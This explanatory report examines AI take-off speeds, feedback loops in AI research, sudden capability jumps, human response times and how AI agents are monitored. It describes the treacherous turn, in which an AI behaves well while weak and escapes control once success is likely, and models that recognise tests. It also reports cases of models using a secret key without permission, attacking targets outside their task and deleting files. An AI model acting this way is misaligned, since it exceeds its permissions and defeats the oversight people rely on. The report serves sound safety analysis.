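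Growth would still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and *r* at 1.386, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, squaring *A* each time. Software quality would then go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million times its starting value in about 19 months. Few researchers expected a literal infinity, so the theorem offers overseers little reassurance. A long delay may make their work harder in one respect, because if training always takes three months while research speeds up, each new model differs more from the last one they tested.

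### What the companies measured in 2026

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, the company measured this by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by the time staff spend on them, and rating how far AI had automated each. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, that alone would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, although AI also helps people with the rest. But this automation means that people no longer follow the individual steps in about a quarter of the work.

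By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Li and colleagues. OpenAI based this figure on how long its agents ran, so a day spent on a hopeless idea counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. OpenAI also noted that more compute was available over the same period and that people still had to steer the work.

In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, Google said its staff use AI in almost all their work on code, technical design and research ideas, though how much they use it depends on the task.

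None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a lot of useful research that only keeps progress at its old rate. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency improvements.

Anthropic also compared how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 the model Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions could save compute by avoiding useless experiments, but a win rate does not measure how much compute they would save.

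Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop already sustains itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and found that each additional point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI did little to measurably raise engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and the true gain is very likely lower still because the engineers' figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, so the newest models may already be closer to 15%.

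## Sudden jumps and how much warning they would give

Even a very fast feedback loop gives overseers something to track if it works through many small improvements. One very large improvement could leave them with safeguards built for a much weaker system. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reviews the arguments for expecting such a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The group found none of the arguments convincing but considers the question open.

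### How a jump could happen

General intelligence might depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. Whoever found it could go from a mediocre system to a very capable one in a single step. Supporters of this view point out that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, so the underlying design may not be complicated. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare.

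A new idea would have a larger effect if a lot of computing power were already available to exploit it. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of an AI researcher, and someone finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute. The company can then run 100 million copies without buying more chips. But easy copying doesn't cause a jump by itself. Millions of people can install a better audio player at once, but they all had a slightly worse one already. An overhang therefore mostly makes a jump bigger when something else causes it.

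A system may also lack one skill that it needs before its other skills are useful. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to go everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become much safer. AI Impacts objects that people can often supply the missing skill themselves and get the benefit earlier, as drivers already do with computer navigation. This doesn't work for every skill, since a computer cannot give a human driver its fast reactions.

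Long tasks have a similar threshold. If any mistake makes the whole task fail, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. An overseer who tracked only whether tasks were completed would see a large jump in ability, although the agent's reliability on each step rose by only nine percentage points.

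Some jumps look sudden only to people outside the company. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 that an internal model had produced. OpenAI's staff could follow the work as it accumulated, but everyone else saw it all at once. Similarly, if a company uses a model internally for a year before releasing it, regulators who examine only released models may see a year of progress in one day.

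### The treacherous turn

A system's behaviour can also change abruptly while its capability rises smoothly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one such case the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it stops cooperating.

Suppose an AI gains 1 if it escapes human control and loses 9 if people catch it trying. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. As that chance rises from 50% to 89% over several versions, the AI behaves well, but at 91% it tries to escape. A company could test the version with an 80% chance a thousand times, see good behavior every time, and learn almost nothing about what the later version will do.

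Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in an online debate about take-off (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that an AI able to conceal 95% of what its actions mean would wait to strike until it could conceal everything.

One objection is that weaker systems would probably try to deceive people and do it badly, which would give a warning. Yudkowsky expects people to misread such signs. He thinks an early system that partly understands its situation will avoid behaviour its operators would notice and dislike, and they will be pleased that it has learned to behave. How much warning people get probably depends on how well AI systems judge their chances of success. An overconfident system would act too early and get caught, but a cautious one might never reveal itself while people could still stop it. Some current models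 recognise tests, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on take-off

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that take-off will probably be gradual. He calls a take-off slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be very fast by historical standards. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a take-off that lasts decades or centuries and "fast" for one that lasts minutes to days.

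Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world, so people would have some practice in dealing with AI before they met the most powerful systems.

Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse versions will come first but denies that they will have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but of little use. A program with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the final program's ability. Institutions can also limit the effects of weaker systems. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because approval and production take much longer. Yudkowsky therefore expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence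 kills everyone within seconds.

Their main historical example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes the human brain work but nowhere near 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for the ability to build reactors or run companies, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't explain how returns to AI research behave. The human case at least shows that a fairly small change to a brain can open up many new abilities at once. AI Impacts suggests another explanation: humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to much better individual brains.

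AI Impacts also gives an economic reason to expect value for money to improve smoothly. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but much more expensive, so value for money would barely jump, though bullet speed might. This is only partly reassuring for overseers, because the danger from an AI system may depend on what it can do, whatever it costs.

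The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. AI was already doing much of the programming at the leading companies before it could do everything that people can, which fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. But world output has not yet doubled in four years, and a fast take-off could still come before it does. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the past, when world output doubled without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long, and found only one or two, none of them after 3000 BC. Christiano still gives a fast take-off a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

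### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

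| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 10 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one invention can affect several trends. Ten events, including the invention of the nuclear bomb, produced robust jumps of at least a century. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

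These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers mostly chose trends where they expected to find them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate set of 50 technologies and estimates that about four of them, or 8%, had a large and robust jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. Even the 8% may be too high. But AI Impacts followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them.

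Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how some of the jumps arose from steady progress. Aeroplanes improved every year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, and people who had tracked only the Atlantic record would have had no warning. The first intercontinental missile caused another jump in 1957, since a missile that flies so far, mostly without power, has to be extremely fast. Grace thinks people could plausibly have predicted that jump by watching rockets improve.

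A jump also often marks the start of faster growth. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, overseers just surprised by one system should expect the next ones to arrive sooner.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at once. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. But a ten-year threshold is far too high for judging whether oversight can keep up. If a company plans its safety tests a year ahead, four years of progress arriving at once would be a serious surprise, yet it would be too small to count as a jump in the study.

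### From under 1% to 79% on one test

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games. The leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% some weeks later, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

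The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model, probably because it ran with a different setup.

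The rise was extremely fast but not entirely sudden, since anyone who followed the scores saw 7.8% and 30.2% before 79%. It also doesn't show that general ability improved as much. The games require many correct decisions in a row, so a modest gain in reliability can produce a large gain in score. A model's scores can also differ greatly between tests. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-2 results would think it nearly as good as Fable 5.2, which scores 93.8% on that test.

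Part of a jump in capability may come from the software around the model. The official ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got the same model to score above Opus 5's 30.2% by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. A company that finds a safeguard adequate for a model in one setup may therefore have to test it again when someone changes the settings.

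The rise could still matter outside the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real tasks, like those in the test, are new and ambiguous and require planning and adaptation. If these were the last skills an agent lacked for some job, its usefulness there could rise as abruptly as its test score.

### How early an ideal observer would notice

Li and colleagues calculated how soon someone could tell accelerating progress from steady progress under nearly perfect conditions. Their imagined observer sees every improvement in AI software and knows exactly when it arrived. Progress is either steady, with improvements arriving at a constant average rate, or accelerating, with each improvement making the next arrive sooner on average. The observer waits for a fixed number of improvements and then decides whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most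 a 5% chance of error in either case.

The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements. The table shows what happens if progress is accelerating, using the feedback equation with *r* at about 1.4. "Months left" is the average time until the equation reaches infinity, followed by the range that covers 90% of cases.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until the observer can tell | Speed of progress by then | Months left |
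|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) |

If each improvement is 1%, improvements arrive about every two days at first. Each wait is partly random, but after 130 waits the observer can see that they are getting shorter. If each improvement is tenfold, the first wait lasts 15 months on average, and a short second wait could easily be luck. By the time the observer has seen enough waits to detect the trend, only about nine days are left.

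Large improvements also make the date less predictable. The chance that the equation reaches infinity within the first year is under 1% with improvements of 10%, but 14% with doublings and 20% with tenfold improvements.

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The model leaves out shortages of compute and data. Nobody knows how large a typical "improvement" really is, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. AI could also become dangerous well before the remaining months run out.

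The model's observer also has several advantages over a real one. The observer starts watching just as any acceleration begins, and knows the original rate of progress and how much each improvement would speed up the next. Without knowing the original rate, an observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. Real observers see papers and product releases, often long after the research behind them. But they may also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as company records of how much research AI does.

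Even an observer who knew from the start that progress was accelerating might have too little time to prepare. Suppose each improvement is a doubling and a government needs 12 months to put a response in place. To have a 95% chance of finishing in time, it has to start while the next doubling is expected to take at least 5.6 months. In the example, the first doubling is expected to take only 4.5 months, so the government would have had to start before the acceleration began.

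## The argument that humans could not respond in time

People could see what an AI system is doing, understand it and want to stop it, and still be too late. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. People can prevent irreversible harm by responding to it only if they notice the problem, judge it, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm becomes irreversible.
2. Faster growth in AI capability leaves them less time to do this.
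3. People and institutions do not speed up as much as AI does, and may even slow down.
4. AI could improve so quickly that people need more time than they have.

If all four claims are true, people could eventually be unable to rely on reacting to problems. They could still prevent harm by acting beforehand, for instance by limiting what a system can access or by not building it.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means existential risk) compares the problem to stopping a car. At 20 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 20 metres before braking, and at twice that speed 40 metres, however good the brakes are. AI Impacts argues that speed reduces control because people need time to make choices that are better than random. It also distinguishes several kinds of speed, each of which needs its own evidence: AI systems may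 act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than earlier technologies did, AI may speed up the invention of other things such as weapons, and society may change faster as a result.

### The timing inequality

The condition in the first premise is an inequality:

noticing + judging + deciding + stopping < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose an agent starts overwriting a company's backups and will finish in three hours. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, 30 to work out that this is not routine maintenance, 60 to reach someone authorized to shut the agent down, and 10 to do it. That adds up to 120 minutes, so they stop the agent with an hour to spare and save some of the backups. An agent that works twice as fast finishes in 90 minutes, and they are half an hour late. An instant kill switch would save only 10 minutes, so they would still be 20 minutes late.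 Authorizing the person on duty to shut the agent down would save up to an hour, which is enough. These numbers are invented, but the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face provides real ones.

The inequality matters most for harm that people cannot undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that if an agent asks a person only after taking an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control. It recommends judging oversight by how often people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they recover, rather than by whether an approval button exists.

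*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that neither careful testing beforehand nor checking the results afterwards removes the need to respond quickly to agents. Developers design agents to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance, so they can't test every sequence of actions, and reviewers who see only the final output miss some errors. This is a good reason to watch agents as they work, but it doesn't apply equally to every system. An agent that can only draft emails for a person to send needs no rapid response, because nothing happens until the person sends them.

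### The incident clock and the growth clock

People face two deadlines. When a running agent begins to do harm, they may have minutes or days to respond. They usually have months from when they begin to prepare a safeguard or rule for current models until newer models make it inadequate. A company that can halt any agent within a minute may still rely on a monitoring program that its newest model can fool.

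*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may fail because agents work at superhuman speed and scale, interact with other agents, and make decisions in ways people have a limited understanding of. Rolling back an irreversible action may be impossible. But greater capability does not always make the incident clock run faster. A smarter agent may take longer over each step, and some harms take a fixed time, as when a bank transfer clears the next day. The clock speeds up mainly when companies use better software to run agents faster, or to run so many that the harm adds up sooner.

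When progress speeds up, more of it happens during a procedure of fixed length. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. A three-month safety review would then span as much progress as two and a half years at today's rate. The table shows how much progress would take place during three procedures, measured in time at today's rate.

| Procedure | At today's pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
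|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day public notice | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Three-month safety review | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Two years to pass a law | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

The table assumes a steady pace during each procedure, but in Chan and colleagues' example the pace keeps rising. If a review started in month 14 and lasted slightly over three months, the software would be 16 times as good as the version under review by the end, compared with about 1.6 times at today's pace. A locked server room would probably still work as a safeguard after such a change, but a monitoring program that depends on understanding the model's reasoning might not.

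Rules can go out of date even if AI progress does not accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by letting them use more computing power when answering, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than policymakers expected when they set it.

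Fast growth also makes past experience less useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agents earn more autonomy by performing reliably. If a company replaces its model every month, a year of good performance is mostly evidence about earlier models.

### Institutions and expertise

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They point out that people would still think, talk and learn at the same speed, so the acceleration would do more than make the same events happen sooner. For people, a tenfold acceleration would be like being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual pace.

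Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course. The comparison is imperfect because faster technology would not have sped up every part of the crisis. Soviet ships would still have needed days to reach Cuba unless someone had built faster ones. But extra time probably did improve the decision in this case. The example also partly answers AI Impacts' doubt about whether deliberate steering plays much of a role in the survival of civilisation.

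Some institutional delays come from rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could shorten the notice period, but it would have to do so before the emergency. Other delays are harder to remove. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) observes that it already takes years to understand the effects of a new technology and develop a response.

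Growth in AI capabilities could also make people slower to respond. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. An engineer who no longer reads the training code has no chance to spot a mistake in it, and after a few years may not recognise the mistake even when someone points to the right line. People would then take longer to notice and judge problems, even though the procedures had not changed. Chan and colleagues do not measure this effect, but they note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee.

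People outside the companies may notice even later. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress could accelerate inside AI laboratories before it has much effect on the economy, so economic statistics may not show it at first. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might briefly give elites more power, which they could use to capture the institutions that are supposed to respond.

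### A race between capability and oversight

An obvious remedy is to put some of the AI researchers to work on oversight. Li and colleagues analyse this with a pair of equations. *A* is the quality of AI software, as in the equation for the feedback loop, and *S* is the quality of oversight, including alignment, control and monitoring. A constant share θ (theta) of the automated workforce works on oversight, and the rest works on capability:

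dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · ((1−θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c′ · S^(1−β′) · (θkA)^λ′

As before, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Oversight research has its own values, λ′ and β′. The constants *c* and *c*′ set the speed of each kind of research. Li and colleagues assume that λ is greater than β, so capability accelerates and reaches infinity at some date. They prove that the ratio S/A then does one of three things as that date approaches:

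- If λ′ − β′ is smaller than λ − β, the ratio falls to zero, so oversight falls ever further behind.
- If λ′ − β′ is larger, the ratio grows without limit.
- If they are exactly equal, the ratio settles at a level that depends on θ.

Except at exact equality, changing the share changes the dates and the size of the ratio but not whether the ratio eventually rises or falls. Oversight can fall behind even while it improves enormously. If λ′ is smaller than λ − β, oversight levels off at some finite level.

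Chan and colleagues' example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and capability improves in proportion to A^1.39. If λ′ and β′ are both 1 for oversight, the second equation becomes dS/dt = c′θkA, so oversight improves in proportion to the number of AI researchers working on it. When A rises tenfold, oversight research runs ten times as fast, but capability research runs about 25 times as fast.

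Let *A* and *S* both start at 1, and assume that each would at first improve equally fast if it had the whole workforce. Dividing one equation by the other and solving gives

S = 1 + K · (A^0.61 − 1) / 0.61, where K = θ / (1−θ)^1.4.

The ratio S/A then develops as follows:

| Software quality (*A*) | S/A with 10% of labour on oversight | S/A with 50% of labour on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
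| 2 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |

The values in both columns tend to zero, as the theorem requires. With half the labour on oversight, the ratio rises slightly at first, so someone who measured it only during the first doubling would wrongly conclude that oversight was winning.

The share of labour spent on oversight still matters a great deal. At a thousand times the starting quality, the ratio is about ten times as high with 50% as with 10%. Capability also takes 2.6 times as long to reach infinity with half the labour on oversight as with none, and about 1.2 times as long with a tenth. If AI becomes dangerous at some finite level of capability, people should care about the ratio at that level and when AI reaches it, not about what happens near infinity, where the equation breaks down. Li and colleagues say their theorem does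 not show that fixed safety spending is useless.

Moving a rising share of labour away from capability could have a larger effect. With the same values of λ and β, the explosion would become steady exponential growth if that share reached 47% by the time software is ten times as good and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as good. Even this might not be enough. Li and colleagues give an example, with different values, in which AI grows only exponentially and the share spent on oversight approaches 100%, but the ratio still falls to zero because oversight research gets harder too quickly.

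Nobody has measured λ′ or β′, so nobody knows which case applies. The model also assumes that people can trust the AI systems that do the oversight research. And a falling ratio may not mean that oversight is failing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about what it calls the capability-control gap, which can widen while the safeguards still have enough margin, or stay the same when the safeguards were inadequate to begin with. The paper adds that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure.

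### Bostrom's fast take-off and the limits of the physical world

A slow take-off in Bostrom's sense would leave people decades or centuries to adapt. In a moderate one, which lasts months or years, they could respond but could not be confident that their response would work. A fast one lasts minutes to days, and Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that in such a case "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." People would then have as little time to respond to the growth in capabilities as to a single incident, and would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

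Bostrom concluded that a moderate or fast take-off looked likely, mainly because of the feedback loop in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on his book, questions whether an AI project would soon provide most of its own improvements. It gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the faster engine saves them 0.05% of their time, so the feedback is tiny.

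The leading AI companies are now far beyond that example, since AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026. This does not make a take-off within days likely, because training runs and experiments still take time. But the argument about oversight does not depend on such a fast take-off. If capability outgrows its safeguards in three months and new safeguards take six, people cannot respond in time.

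The more general objection is that thinking faster does not speed up the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 6* attributes a version of this to the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects progress to be held up by slower processes. Chan and colleagues mention similar bottlenecks in scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation. Sandberg (2018) adds that large machinery responds slowly however quickly a computer signals it.

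Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tests this objection in a simulation. An agent picks hypotheses and tests them one after another. Intelligence only affects which hypothesis it picks, while each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent with intelligence *b* identifies a useful hypothesis with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of success on each test is

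b + (1 − b) · r.

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with *b* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with *b* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or ninefold, no matter how rare useful hypotheses are. Each test in the simulated physical world took 100 times as long as in the digital one, and even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital world.

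Luuk also made the agent wait for authorisation at certain points. In the digital world, these waits cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting. This suggests that mandatory approvals slow the most capable systems the most, if the systems cannot get around them.

The simulation supports the objection less strongly than its results appear to, because it assumes that each test takes a fixed amount of time. A more intelligent system might design quicker experiments or run many at once. Luuk also accepts that the objection is weak where everything is digital, and that a system needs no experiments if it can gain access to something dangerous that already exists. AI research is largely digital, and so are the attacks on computer systems that worry many overseers. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses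 would not help much against a dangerous model inside the company that developed it.

Physical delays can also hold back the defenders. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. So the objection is convincing when an AI would have to invent and build new technology within days, but it does not show that people would generally have enough time.

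### Faster overseers and earlier decisions

AI can also help people respond faster. In the backup example, an AI monitor that noticed and judged the problem instantly would cut the company's response time from 120 minutes to 70, within the 90-minute deadline. But if the agent doubled in speed again, the deadline would fall to 45 minutes and the company would miss it, because deciding and stopping alone take 70. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly conclude that superintelligent advisers might help a lot, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people could respond.

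Letting the AI monitor also make the decision would remove most of the remaining delay. People would then depend on the monitor being right, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. They are more hopeful about cybersecurity, where attacks and defences could both operate at AI speed, but they note that slow organisational procedures may delay the defenders even there.

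Decisions made in advance also save time. If the company had already agreed that anyone on duty may halt an agent that touches the backups, it would avoid the 60-minute search for someone with authority. If it also had an AI monitor, only the 10 minutes for the shutdown would remain. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans now and activate them as evidence emerges, because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Planning ahead is a good way to speed up the response to the kinds of incident that people foresee.

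Preparing safeguards and rules in advance helps less when the problem is rapid capability growth, because nobody can test a safeguard on a model that does not exist yet, and a rule written for today's models may not fit the next ones. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would give overseers more time before the next model arrived, so they would not need to work faster.

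## Monitoring what AI systems do

AI agents at the leading AI companies now do too much for staff to watch directly, so the companies record the agents' activity and use other AI models to check the records for problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well this works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

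### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence of what an AI agent did is a log of its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. A log records what happened, but often not why or whether anyone had allowed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released that September, describes a simulation in which a user asked the model why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Using a key can be a normal part of debugging, so a monitor also needs the conversation to see that the user had not clearly permitted the model to use this one.

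A model's chain of thought can reveal the motive for an action, and sometimes the plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "unique opportunity for AI safety", but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), such monitoring works only if a model that carries out a harmful action requiring reasoning writes the incriminating reasoning in a form the monitor can read. An action simple enough to need no reasoning may leave the monitor nothing to read.

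Developers can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces each word. A small program called a classifier can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to precede harmful output. OpenAI uses such classifiers against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When one detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. This method can work even if the model doesn't write out any reasoning. But the patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. It is still investigating whether the method can detect misaligned agents.

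Testing before release is the only one of the four methods that can reveal a problem before anyone uses the model. It misses whatever the testers did not think to try, and small changes to a test can greatly change the results. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

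*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument, which relied heavily on such tests, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good enough at stealth, or at understanding its own situation, to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers replied that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, although nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers also noted that the developer is trying to improve some of these abilities because they make a model more useful. A test result showing that a model lacks them may therefore soon be out of date.

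An agent can also report its own mistakes, as Claude Code did after deleting the developer's files in September. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often four models reported themselves when given an optional tool for doing so. They reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it and none of the most serious ones. Self-reports are therefore a useful addition to other monitoring, but the absence of a report is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

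### How an alert reaches a person

OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra with a second model, which reads the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results as it works and looks for signs that the agent is exceeding what the user asked for. The monitor assigns a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means that the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. When the agent is used inside OpenAI, the most urgent alerts page the security team, who can stop the work. For customers, the system can pause or end the conversation automatically, and in some products the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume.

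The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action first, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Some requests sent through one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers carry nothing that links them into a single conversation. The monitor can flag such a request but cannot see the whole task or pause it.

### The volume problem

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions finds 9.5 of them a day on average. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing these roughly 1,010 alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of staff time every day.

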